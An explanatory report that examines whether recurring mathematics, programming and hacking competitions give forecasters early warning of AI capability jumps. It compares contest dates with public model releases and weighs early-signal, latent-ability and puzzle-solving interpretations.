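# Do recurring public competitions give early warning of jumps in AI ability?

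## How recurring competitions work and what counts as early warning

A recurring competition is a public contest held repeatedly in a similar format, with new problems each time. Many began as tests of human skill, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, which dates from 1959, and the hacking contest at the DEF CON security conference, which dates from 1996. In recent years AI developers and outside researchers have entered AI systems in these contests, or scored the systems on the same problems afterwards, and some organisers now run contests in which only AI systems compete. The results interest forecasters because if an ability appears in a contest months before the public can buy it or criminals can use it, people who watch the contest have time to prepare. Whether contests give this early warning depends a good deal on which dates one compares.

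### Four kinds of contest

An AI system can take part in several ways. In a live entry, it competes during the contest, on problems that are not yet public. In a separate AI track, it attempts the contest's problems under that track's own rules. In an exhibition match, it competes against people as a demonstration, outside the official ranking. In a rerun, someone tests it on the problems after the contest has ended.

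Hacking competitions are the most frequent of the contests. In the usual format, capture the flag (CTF), organisers write security puzzles, hide a string of text (the flag) in each, and award points to teams that recover it. Janse van Rensburg and Baker (2021), in *CTF Events*, a study for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, drew on data from 879 public events, which typically lasted one to a few days. Some organisers fix a puzzle's point value in advance, while others lower it as more teams solve the puzzle. In the rarer attack-defence format, teams fight for control of a set of computers. AI systems enter these competitions in several ways. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made live entries in seven hacking contests between February and June 2025. UMassCTF's *“Old Fashioned” Division* (2026) described a contest with identical puzzles in two divisions, one open to AI agents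 (AI models that work through a task in many steps, using tools, with little or no human help) and the other for teams that use AI only as an assistant. AI Village's *HalCTF*, at DEF CON in 2026, was a contest for autonomous agents.

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is held yearly. Participating countries propose problems, a committee in the host country draws up a secret shortlist, and a jury of team leaders picks six. Each solution earns from 0 to 7 points, for a maximum of 42. According to the IMO, about half the contestants receive medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. About one contestant in twelve therefore wins gold, and the score needed depends on how that year's students did. The IMO's *General Regulations* (2025) bar computers from the examination room, so AI systems have to be tested separately. In 2025 Google DeepMind had the IMO grade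 its system's answers, while OpenAI, as GDN Online reported, did not officially enter. In 2026 AI companies received the problems after the students had finished, worked to a time limit and sent their answers to the organisers for grading, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Programming olympiads are also held yearly and differ mainly in the marking, which is done by software that runs each contestant's program against test cases.

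Kaggle, a website that Google owns, hosts contests in which teams build models to make predictions or solve problems. A company or research group supplies the task and the data, and a formula scores the entries. As Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard* explains, Kaggle posts scores on the public part of the test data to a leaderboard during the contest, then uses scores on the private part to decide the final ranking. In some contests, teams submit code instead of predictions. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Kaggle staff, describes how the site can run submitted models on an isolated machine with no network access, so that the test data cannot leak. Only some Kaggle contests return as a series, such as the AI Mathematical Olympiad, for which an international team of mathematicians writes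 new problems. AI has always taken part in Kaggle contests as the models that human teams build. More recently, it has also taken part as agents that do the human team's share of the work.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research arm of the US military, runs a recurring series of prize challenges, each lasting a few years and covering a new subject. A single challenge may have only two scored rounds. In the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, DARPA had flaws planted in real open-source software, and teams built systems to find and repair them. Teams earned points for finding a flaw, proving that it existed, patching it correctly, and doing all this quickly and accurately, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. In the August 2024 semifinal, seven teams won $2 million each and advanced to the final (DARPA, 2024). The final took place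 a year later. The rules forbade human interaction, so every entrant was an AI system competing live. The challenge therefore had no human baseline, meaning results from human contestants against which to rank an AI system.

### What a contest score measures

A score depends on both the model and everything its operators put around it. Elicitation means using prompts, tools and computing time to get a model to show its full ability. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, runs its attempts and chooses what to submit.

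PicoCTF is a contest for high-school students that includes some expert-level puzzles. For part of the March 2025 contest, an Anthropic researcher typed the puzzles into Claude's ordinary chat window and talked through them with the model, and progress was slow. Once the same model had access to Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with hacking tools, its score climbed much faster. Someone who saw only the chat sessions would have greatly underestimated its ability.

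Small accidents can also affect rankings. In another contest that month, between AI agents and people, the researcher in charge of Claude was moving house and started it 32 minutes late. Claude finished 30th of 161 teams and fourth of the eight AI teams. Anthropic estimated that it would have finished 22nd, and first among the AI teams, if it had started on time.

The same problem appears at the IMO as a gap between the companies' entries and reruns of the contest. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems in 2025. *MathArena* (2025), a project that reruns newly released mathematics contests, found that the best models it tested scored slightly under 40% on the same paper. The companies used different systems from the models available to MathArena, so elicitation accounts for an unknown part of the gap. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians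 Aren’t Impressed* reported that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, told the press the organisation could not validate how much computing the AI systems had used or whether people had helped them.

A contest result dates from when someone had a capable model, had built a good enough harness for it, and chose to enter, so the underlying ability may be older.

### Jumps, deployment and lead time

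A capability jump is a rise in what AI systems can do that is clearly larger than the earlier trend predicts. It takes at least two results to set a trend and a third to depart from it, so a yearly contest needs at least three years of results before anyone can identify a jump. The IMO has about three years of AI results. According to The Standard, Google's system solved four problems in 2024, and two Chinese companies' models solved all six in 2026. GDN Online reports that Google's and OpenAI's models each solved five in 2025. AI went from a silver-medal score to gold and then to full marks, and each step made news, but the number of problems solved rose steadily by one a year, so it shows no jump. The contest cannot register any further rise, because the 2026 models already reached the maximum of 42 points.

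The AI Cyber Challenge had only two rounds. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams' systems found 37% of the planted flaws in the semifinal and 86% in the final. This large rise may well have been a jump, but there is no earlier trend to compare it with.

Deployed capability is an ability that people outside the developer can use, or that is already having effects in the world. This definition covers three events that can be years apart. The availability date is when a publicly available model can first do the task. The use date is when people start to rely on it for real work. The effects date is when the consequences become visible at scale, for instance in the number of software flaws that companies have to fix.

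The AI Cyber Challenge shows how the release of a system and its practical use can come at different times. DARPA announced the winners on August 8, 2025, and four of the seven finalists released their systems as open-source software that same day. DARPA and a partner agency also added $1.4 million in prizes for putting the technology into real infrastructure software. Programme manager Andrew Carney said the money would go to teams that could demonstrate they had done so, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025). The added prizes suggest that the agencies did not expect use to follow automatically.

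The measure that connects a contest to any of these dates is the lead time:

$$\text{lead time} = \text{deployment date} - \text{contest date}$$

Economists call an indicator leading if it moves before the thing it is used to predict, coincident if it moves at the same time, and lagging if it moves afterward. A leading indicator has a positive lead time, and a lagging indicator has a negative one.

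How much warning a contest gives can depend heavily on which date counts as deployment. Suppose that on August 1, 2031, at a yearly hacking contest, an AI agent breaks into a common type of database server without help, the first time this has happened at any contest. A later rerun shows that a model already on public sale for three months before the contest could do the same. Six months after the contest, security firms start selling tests run by such agents. A year after that, break-ins to these servers are clearly above their old trend.

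| Deployment date chosen | Date | Lead time | The contest was a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability: a public model can do it | May 1, 2031 | −3 months | lagging indicator |
| Use: people rely on it for real work | February 1, 2032 | +6 months | leading indicator |
| Effects: consequences visible at scale | February 1, 2033 | +18 months | leading indicator |

Two people could agree on every fact in this story and still disagree about whether the contest gave a warning.

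A yearly schedule also delays any warning. If an ability emerges at a random time between two yearly contests, the next contest is six months away on average. The delay is shorter when contests are spread through the year, as hacking contests are.

### Hits, misses and useful warnings

*Forecast verification*, a guide that meteorologists maintain, shows how to score warnings by sorting yes-or-no forecasts into four categories. A hit is a predicted event that occurred, a miss is an event that occurred without a prediction, a false alarm is a predicted event that did not occur, and a correct negative is a day when no event was predicted and none occurred. The guide's made-up year of rain forecasts has 82 hits, 23 misses, 38 false alarms and 222 correct negatives. The forecasts caught 82 of 105 rainy days (78%), and 38 of the 120 rain warnings (32%) were false alarms.

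Overall accuracy in that year was 83%, but someone who predicted "no rain" every day would have been right on 260 of 365 days, or 71%, without ever giving a warning. The rarer the event, the higher the accuracy someone can get by never predicting it, so accuracy is a misleading measure of early warning for capability jumps, which are rare.

For contests, a hit is a jump in results followed by a jump in deployed capability. A miss is a jump in deployed capability that no contest showed beforehand, even if a contest catches up later. A false alarm is a jump in contest results with no comparable jump in deployed capability afterward. False alarms need a time limit fixed in advance, because otherwise a defender of contests can always say that the deployment is still coming.

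A correct warning can also come too late to be useful. Coudert and Idier (2017), who built a warning system for banking crises in the euro area, point out that requiring banks to hold more capital takes time to affect lending, and that doing so just before a crisis makes matters worse. They conclude that a useful signal has to come at least one to three years ahead. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, also judges indicators by what policymakers need in order to act on them, including suitable timing and stability.

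A warning from a contest is also useful only if the lead time exceeds the time needed to respond. In the invented case, suppose a hospital needs nine months to replace its database servers. The contest came 18 months before the effects date, which is enough time, but only six months before the use date, which is not. If attackers could do damage as soon as a capable model went on sale, the hospital would need the warning before the availability date, and the contest came three months after it. People also can't start responding to a result until it is public. Anthropic says it entered its 2025 contests "quietly", and any delay between a contest and its publication reduces the lead time by the same amount.

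How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how expensive they are compared with missed events. *Forecast verification* gives the example of fog at airports, where a missed event is so expensive that forecasters may reasonably warn too often. A government agency that fears a sudden rise in automated hacking could likewise accept many false alarms from contests if its response is cheap, but not if the response is to rebuild a hospital network.

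### Why a formal test is out of reach

The economist Clive Granger devised a standard test of whether one series of numbers helps to predict another. An analyst first predicts this year's deployed capability from last year's, then adds last year's contest result and checks whether the errors shrink by more than chance would explain. The simplest version has three unknowns: a constant, the weight on past deployment and the weight on the past contest. Three years of AI results at the IMO yield only two usable observations, since the earliest year has no predecessor, and that is too few to estimate the three unknowns. A decade would yield nine, with perhaps one or two jumps among them. Yearly data also hide any lead shorter than a year, because a contest jump in July and a deployment in December are recorded under the same year.

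The shortage of jumps also limits what a count of hits can show. Suppose contests had given warning of three jumps out of three. An indicator that catches only 37% of jumps would still catch three in a row about one time in twenty, so a perfect record on three jumps doesn't rule out a rather poor indicator. *Forecast verification* recommends putting error bounds on any such score, especially for rare events, and here the bounds would cover most of the range from 0 to 100%.

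Hacking contests are numerous, but they differ too much in difficulty to form a single series. In PicoCTF, which ended on March 17, 2025, Claude solved 32 of 41 puzzles. On April 4 it entered PlaidCTF, a much harder contest, and solved none. Plotted as one series, those results would look like a collapse in ability in under three weeks. Pooling different kinds of contest creates another problem, because many of the entries use the same few models. One strong new model can raise scores in hacking, mathematics and programming within a few months, so a forecaster might count three successful warnings when there was only one.

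With so few cases, the workable method is to put the dated contest results beside the dated deployments and judge each pair by hand. The meteorologists' guide calls this "eyeball" verification and recommends it for anyone who has only a few forecasts, but warns that it is very prone to the biases of the person judging.

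## Three views of what a competition result tells forecasters

Anyone who matches contest results to later events by hand starts with a view of what a result means, and people who follow AI hold at least three such views. The early-signal view is that contests reveal new abilities before laboratory tests or everyday use do. The latent-ability view is that earlier models already had the ability and close observers knew it, so the contest only recorded it at its next scheduled date. The puzzle view is that contests measure skill at tidy problems with checkable answers, which is a poor guide to performance on messy work.

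### Contests as an early signal

The early-signal view holds only if contest scores are trustworthy, and Sculley and colleagues give the fullest argument that they are. In traditional machine learning, researchers split a pool of examples at random, train a model on one part and test it on the rest. A good score means that the model will probably do well on further examples from the same pool. People who use today's AI models also want them to handle tasks unlike any in their training data. Only a new task can test for that, but developers train on so much of the internet that nobody can be sure a published task is new. The Kaggle team found detailed knowledge of the contents of Kaggle's standard test datasets in every major language model it tested.

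The team therefore proposes a strict rule that treats a test as leaked once anyone has shared it online or sent it over a network to a model. Under this rule, a contest can be secure because many independent teams attempt the task within the same short period, when it is new to all of them, but a published benchmark (a fixed set of test problems that researchers reuse) never can be. Some Kaggle contests ask for answers that nobody knows yet. In CAFA 5, for example, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins before any laboratory had determined them, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published findings.

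Contest data can also leak the answers. In a Kaggle contest on detecting alien radio signals, the organisers added artificial signals to real telescope data but generated them at a different numerical precision, and that difference alone was enough to identify them. Sculley and colleagues reply that when thousands of teams examine the same data, someone soon finds such a flaw.

All this supports the soundness of contest scores, but a sound score can still come late. Sculley and colleagues themselves list the link between contest results and real-world performance among the subjects that need study, though they give one encouraging example. In a contest to predict how quickly mRNA vaccines break down, entrants improved on the best existing predictions by 25% in four weeks, and the hosts found that the solutions also worked on much longer molecules than those in the contest. Sculley and colleagues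 all did this work at Kaggle, which has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

A prize open to everyone should uncover an AI ability sooner than one laboratory would, if single teams often miss what a model can do. Petrov and Volkov (2025) make this argument in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, writing that a team testing a model alone tries only a few ways of using it and so tends to underestimate it. In a test by Meta, for example, AI succeeded on 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw, but a Google security team then modified the agent and reached 100%. On a set of hacking puzzles, researchers had reported a success rate of up to 40% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, until a different group spent five weeks looking for better ways to use the same model and reached 92%. Petrov and Volkov work at Palisade Research, which ran AI tracks at two hacking contests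 in 2025 and offered $7,500 for the first.

That contest gives the argument mixed support. Based on trials of its own agent, Palisade chose 20 puzzles and expected AI to solve about half of them, but four of the seven AI agents solved 19. However, one of those four was a different Palisade agent, an off-the-shelf coding agent with some added instructions. It solved as many puzzles as the entry from an outside team that had spent about 500 hours building its software. The contest revealed an ability that Palisade's trials had missed, but Palisade could have found it by testing a second agent itself.

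Anthropic adds that a contest result reliably shows what a model and its operators could do on that date, because a contest of a few days is too short to retrain the model. In contests where teams defend a network, human attackers also adapt to what Claude does, as real attackers would.

Both Anthropic and Palisade value being able to compare AI with human contestants. "Better than most of the teams" makes sense even to an official who cannot interpret "60% on a benchmark". However, the comparison depends on who takes part. At the larger of Palisade's contests, the best AI agent finished in the top 10% of registered teams, but only in the top 21% of teams that had solved anything.

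### Contests as a record of earlier ability

Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research group Epoch AI, argued in the group's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that AI's gold-medal results at the 2025 IMO reflected latent ability. In March, models had done badly on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of similar difficulty, but Burnham wrote at the time that they had much of the "raw material" for several of its problems and needed only minor improvements. In May, Google announced that a new version of Gemini had solved one of the contest's medium-hard problems. Burnham saw the July gold medals as a continuation of this progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. The improvement was in reliability, as each new system had only one submission and produced five proofs without a gap.

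*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for this view. Huang and Yang took models publicly released before the olympiad and ran them in a harness, where the model writes a solution, then reviews and improves it. Next, a different prompt makes the same model act as a strict grader and list every error and gap. The model revises its proof, and the cycle repeats until the proof passes five checks or the system abandons the attempt. Part of the benefit is more room to reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 tokens (fragments of words) of reasoning per query, and it almost always used them all on its first attempt. Each further step gave it up to 32,768 more.

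With this harness, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved five of the six problems. The same model had scored 31.6% in MathArena's test, even though it could choose the best of 32 attempts at each problem. Huang and Yang ran their test after the problems were public, so they could have tuned the harness to them, knowingly or not. MathArena later removed that doubt when it ran the harness on a university contest held after the code came out. With the harness, Gemini scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 students. The model alone scored 57.7% and would have placed 92nd.

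If Huang and Yang are right, models already on sale before the olympiad could win gold, so the contest result came after the ability was publicly available. Hacking benchmarks show a similar pattern. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) reviewed several in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* and found that adding a harness raised scores more than moving to the next generation of models. A sudden rise in contest results can therefore come from a better harness for an old model.

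But latent ability does not fully explain the gold medals. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a Google paper, compared the company's gold-medal system with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a harder set of proofs, which human experts graded.

| System | Harder proofs overall | Newly written problems only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 17.6% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Huang and Yang's harness | 24.8% | 17.5% |
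| Google's gold-medal system | 65.7% | 61.1% |

The harness added less than two percentage points on new problems, so the gold-medal system seems to have had ability that the public model lacked. The olympiad could not show this difference because both had solved five problems there.

Close observers also knew less beforehand than the latent-ability view implies. Before the contest, Burnham wrote in Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* that there was a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, enough for a bronze or silver medal. He gave only a 5% chance that a language model would find a truly creative solution or solve problem 3 or problem 6, which are normally the hardest. Google's and OpenAI's models then solved problem 3. Burnham explains that problem 3 was unusually easy that year, which is fair, but he still predicted the direction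 of progress better than its size.

People further from the research can be much slower to learn what AI can do. Macaulay and colleagues, who help run a university hacking society, asked the organisers of a beginners' contest about their AI policy. The organisers replied that they didn't need one because language models were not much help. An agent the researchers later built solved twenty of the contest's puzzles in under ten minutes. Even if a contest only confirms what a few specialists know, it may still give everyone else early warning.

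### Contests as a test of puzzle-solving

*Cybersecurity AI*, by Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), states the puzzle view most bluntly, even though the team wins these contests itself. The paper reports on five hacking contests that the team's agent, CAI, entered in 2025, including one for AI teams in which it took the $50,000 top prize. It then argues that such victories prove little about security skill. A typical capture-the-flag puzzle is static and has a known solution, so an AI agent can win through speed and by working on many puzzles at once. Victories are even weaker evidence of skill when developers train and tune their systems to capture flags. Here the paper cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

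They illustrate the point with two imaginary security professionals. One spends 10,000 hours on CTFs and becomes superb at recognising patterns and recalling known attacks. The other spends 100 hours on CTFs, then moves on to finding new kinds of flaw, designing defences and studying new technologies. The first would win the contest, but the authors would expect more from the second in a real job. They say AI agents have become the ultimate CTF specialists. Actual security work involves ambiguous alerts, many false alarms, and opponents who change their methods. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025), by the developers of the same agent, adds that a contestant knows every puzzle has a solution, while someone guarding an industrial plant may be investigating a threat that does not exist.

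The differences that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe are real, but their paper has no data on how much these matter. They write that success in CTFs does not correlate with real progress in security, yet they neither measure real security work nor calculate a correlation. They concede that the gap will remain "unmeasurable" until someone builds better tests. They still rely on a contest result when it suits them, concluding from CAI's strong showing in an industrial-security contest that industrial operators can no longer rely on defences that work at human speed. That conclusion does not follow if success in CTFs is such a poor measure of real ability. The researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI and sells subscriptions to the model behind it, and the paper also advertises both.

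They propose replacing puzzle contests with attack-defence contests. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), from the same group, reports "competitive but limited performance" by AI in this format. In one set of matches, the company's model beat Claude Sonnet 4 on 30% of the machines, tied on 50% and lost on 20%. Those figures compare two AI models and don't show how either would fare against a skilled human.

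*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) makes a more careful argument and has no product to promote. It is about benchmarks, but much of it also applies to contests. If someone can define a task precisely enough to score it automatically, a developer can also train a model on thousands of tasks like it. Using new problems does not prevent this, because a model that has never seen this year's puzzles may have trained on many of the same type. Its score may then overstate how well it would handle anything else. This is a serious objection to the argument of Sculley and colleagues, which depends on the problems being new.

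Kapoor and colleagues also think that benchmarks can understate ability. Evaluators run hundreds of tasks on small budgets and report an average, and an agent may fail for trivial reasons, such as a test meant to block bots. They argue that for early warning, an agent's best performance with plenty of money and a little human help matters more, since others may soon be able to do the same routinely. They had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention and cost about $1,000, including $25 for development. The researchers told Apple four weeks before publishing their findings, because agents might soon flood the store with spam.

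Some of this criticism does not apply to contests, because entrants want to win and can spend money to do so. Macaulay and colleagues report that at least one team spent about $8,000 on AI models at one European contest in October 2025. The result is therefore closer to a best case than an average. The organisers still have to set tasks they can score, so the problem of training for the test remains.

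In mathematics, the puzzle view rests on a difference in timescale. Daniel Litt, a mathematician quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, noted that olympiad contestants have an average of an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed long-term planning and a lack of training data among the likely obstacles to AI doing such research on its own, though he said some or all of them might soon be overcome. Noam Brown of OpenAI, also quoted by Willison, stressed that the company had used new general-purpose techniques for tasks whose results are hard to check, rather than building its model for the olympiad. If those techniques also work on longer problems, the medal was a better sign of progress towards research than the difference in timescale suggests.

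Other test results have led people to expect faster real-world change than followed. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the researcher Tom Adamczewski says that if he had known in 2020 that AI would one day answer half the questions in GPQA, a benchmark of very hard science questions, he would have predicted far larger effects on the economy than followed. Burnham, on the same podcast, thinks people expected too much. A good score shows that a model can do tasks like those in the test, and anything more is a separate prediction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example of how such predictions fail: an AI agent wrote working code, but people still had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

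### Four questions that divide the views

The three views lead to different expectations about the record of past contests.

| Question | Early-signal view | Latent-ability view | Puzzle view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which came first, the contest result or the deployed capability? | The contest, often by long enough to act on | The capability, in a public model with a good enough harness | No regular order, and many false alarms |
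| Are results from different years comparable? | Roughly, with human contestants as the scale | Poorly, because a few easy or hard problems can hide a year's progress | Perhaps, but only as a measure of puzzle-solving |
| Is the published record representative? | Fairly, if entry is open and many teams compete | It makes abilities look newer than they are | It flatters AI, because developers enter and publicise what they have trained for |
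| Do contests add to other evidence? | Yes, they reveal what in-house tests miss | A little, mostly about reliability | Very little about real work, unless the format changes |

The early-signal and latent-ability views can both be right about which came first in the same contest, if one counts from the use date and the other from the availability date. To distinguish between the views, a forecaster needs cases in which no public model could have done the task on the day of the contest, even with an excellent harness. Reruns can help identify such cases if the people running them put in as much effort as the original entrants did.

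Comparing results across years is difficult partly because contests use new questions each time, which is also what makes them trustworthy. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes testing all models at the same time on secret questions and then discarding the questions, much as in a school exam, but acknowledges that this makes models from different rounds harder to compare. Human contestants can provide a common scale only if they stay much the same from year to year. Burnham calls medals "a fickle metric" because what is hard for the students who set the standard may be easy for AI. In open hacking contests, the human field is also changing. Macaulay and colleagues describe scoreboards on which people who work unaided compete with people who hand the puzzles to an AI agent. An AI entrant that finishes halfway up such a scoreboard in 2026 has therefore beaten a different field from one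 that did so in 2023.

Published results could make AI look better or worse than it is. Before the 2025 olympiad, Burnham noticed that Google had said very little about AlphaProof, its specialised system for mathematical proofs, since the system's success a year earlier. Burnham suspected that the company might release new results only if they were impressive, which would make AI look better than it was. Results also understate AI's ability when a capable system never enters. Palisade invited nine security start-ups to its first contest, and none accepted.

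Whether contests add anything to other evidence depends on how closely different abilities are linked. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham analysed scores from many benchmarks and found that a single dimension, which he calls general capability, accounted for about half of the variation. A weaker second dimension distinguished models that were good at working as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The highest-scoring models on this dimension were all versions of Claude, hence the title.

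Burnham offers two explanations for the dominant dimension. There may be one deep ability that improves everything at once. A forecaster could then learn a lot about AI in general from a contest, but almost any other good test would be as useful, so the contest would add little. Alternatively, developers may be working on many unrelated skills at once because customers want them all. A hacking contest would then provide information that a mathematics test could not, but only about hacking. Burnham takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

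## Mathematics and programming olympiads

Olympiad results are easier to date than those of most other contests. The organisers keep the problems secret until the exam begins, the marking is strict, and AI developers usually announce their scores within days or weeks.

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the programming counterpart of the IMO and is also for school students. It has two five-hour sessions of three problems each. Each problem is worth up to 100 points, and a program that handles only the easier cases earns partial credit. In the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer for five hours, and a solution counts only if it passes every hidden test. AtCoder, a Japanese contest website, holds yearly World Tour Finals for about a dozen of the world's best programmers. Problems in the algorithm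 division have exact solutions, while contestants in the heuristic division spend many hours improving their score on an open-ended task.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

| Date | Contest | Developer | Result | Conditions | Was the model public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | IMO | Google DeepMind | 28/42, silver level | Problems translated into a formal language; up to three days of computing | No |
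| 2024 | IOI | OpenAI | 49th percentile, just below bronze | Model and harness built for the contest | No |
| July 2025 | AtCoder, heuristic | OpenAI | 2nd, behind one of 12 humans | Exhibition match; ten hours without human help | No |
| July 2025 | IMO | OpenAI | 35/42, gold level | Own test under exam timing; former medallists graded it | No |
| July 2025 | IMO | Google DeepMind | 35/42, gold level | Official grading | No |
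| August 2025 | IOI | OpenAI | 6th when ranked with 330 humans | Online AI track; human time and submission limits | No |
| September 2025 | ICPC | OpenAI | 12/12, would have come 1st | Could run code; no internet | One of two models (GPT-5) |
| September 2025 | ICPC | Google DeepMind | 10/12, would have come 2nd | Remote, under ICPC rules | Only a lighter version |
| Summer 2026 | AtCoder, both divisions | OpenAI | 1st in both | Exhibition match; no internet in the algorithm final | Comparable model released that week |
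| July 2026 | IMO | RedNote, Huawei | 42/42 each | Problems sent after the students had finished; time limit | RedNote's was in beta |
| July 2026 | IMO | NVIDIA | 30/42, gold level | Official grading; no tools or internet | Base model yes, tuned versions later |
| August 2026 | IOI | NVIDIA | 535.4/600, above every human | Live but unofficial and unsupervised | Base model yes, tuned version planned |

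In 2024, Google and OpenAI built systems specially for the contests. Google's pair, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, finished one point below the gold cutoff at the IMO, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026). AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, while AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry with its own specialised tools. The pair needed two to three days of computing, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, whereas students had two sessions of four and a half hours. OpenAI's IOI entry that year was a heavily tuned model inside a complicated, hand-built harness.

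A year later, general-purpose models did much better. OpenAI's IMO model wrote its proofs in ordinary English and used no tools. Google's system also worked in ordinary language, though the company had given it past solutions and some general hints, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). Both scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold, and 67 of the 630 students also reached that threshold, Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported. OpenAI then entered its unmodified IMO model in the IOI as part of a group of models, with a simple harness choosing between their answers. The IMO model was the strongest in the group, which outscored all but five human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025). OpenAI's IOI result had risen from the 49th percentile to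 the 98th in a year, with a much simpler harness.

In 2026 AI models reached the maximum score at the IMO, so later models can't score higher. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that RedNote, a Chinese social media company, scored full marks with a model that was still in beta, which it promised to release openly "in the near future". Huawei also announced a perfect score. Only seven of the 666 students got full marks, according to *IA alcança humanos e gabarita Olimpíada Internacional de Matemática* (Estado de Minas, 2026).

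The chipmaker NVIDIA entered a weaker system but documented it far better. Moshkov and colleagues report that three versions of its Nemotron 3 Ultra model began by writing 384 attempted proofs for each problem. Two of the versions then judged each attempt a total of 16 times. If no proof passed all 16 judgments, the models revised the most promising ones and tried again, for up to eight rounds. The system earned full marks on four problems and one point each on problems 3 and 6.

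NVIDIA did better at the IOI in August. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ran on up to 760 of the company's processors. It generated up to 1,000 programs per problem in the last of five rounds but kept to the human limit of 50 submissions per problem. It beat the best student, Xu Qiwen of China, who scored 498.27 (People's Daily Online, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026). Five later runs with a simpler version of the procedure scored between 495.0 and 545.8, so the lowest-scoring run would have finished just behind Xu.

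This is the only known live AI run at the 2026 IOI. No company seems to have announced an AI result from the 2026 ICPC World Finals.

### How soon the public had the same ability

When OpenAI announced its IMO score on July 19, 2025, its researcher Alexander Wei said the company had no plans to release the model, or a similar one, in the coming months. Wei's colleague Jerry Tworek later said a release by the end of the year was possible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). Forecasters rarely get such a clear public warning from a developer that an ability exists some time before others can use it.

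Public models at the time seemed far behind. The best model in MathArena's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13 of 42 points, below the 19 required for even a bronze medal.

Other developers caught up by the end of the year. In December 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published V3.2-Speciale, a model that anyone could download. According to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), it was the first such model to reach gold-medal scores on both the 2025 IMO and the 2025 IOI. If its release counts as the deployment date, the IMO gave four to five months' warning, and Wei's "coming months" was about right. By March 2026, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2, a far smaller open model, had reached gold level on the 2025 IMO, IOI and ICPC problems.

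However, the lead disappears if we count what a public model could do with a good harness. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was on sale before the olympiad, produced five correct solutions with Huang and Yang's harness. The lead for the IOI falls in between. Ficek and colleagues credit Samadi's group with the first gold-level IOI score from an open model, and the group first posted its paper in October 2025, about two months after the contest.

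OpenAI used GPT-5 at the ICPC finals in Baku, four weeks after releasing the model to the public on August 7, 2025. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the company said GPT-5 answered 11 of the 12 problems correctly, as many as the best human team solved. An experimental model solved the last one on its ninth submission. The experimental model also chose which solutions to submit, so a customer using GPT-5 alone might not have known which of its programs to trust.

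Google's ICPC result came from an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Lin and Cheng (2025) explain in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that subscribers to Google's most expensive plan had only a lighter version. Google's system solved a problem that none of the 139 university teams solved, about filling reservoirs through a network of ducts. Lin and Cheng report that a similar version reached gold level on the 2023 and 2024 finals in internal tests. The ICPC confirmed that the submitted solutions were correct but did not check the system that produced them.

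The 2026 AtCoder finals came closest to coinciding with a model release. OpenAI's system scored 8,300 points in the algorithm division, and the best human 4,300. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). GPT-5.6 went on sale that week. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also won the heuristic division by a wide margin the day before the algorithm contest, although the organisers had picked a problem meant to favour humans.

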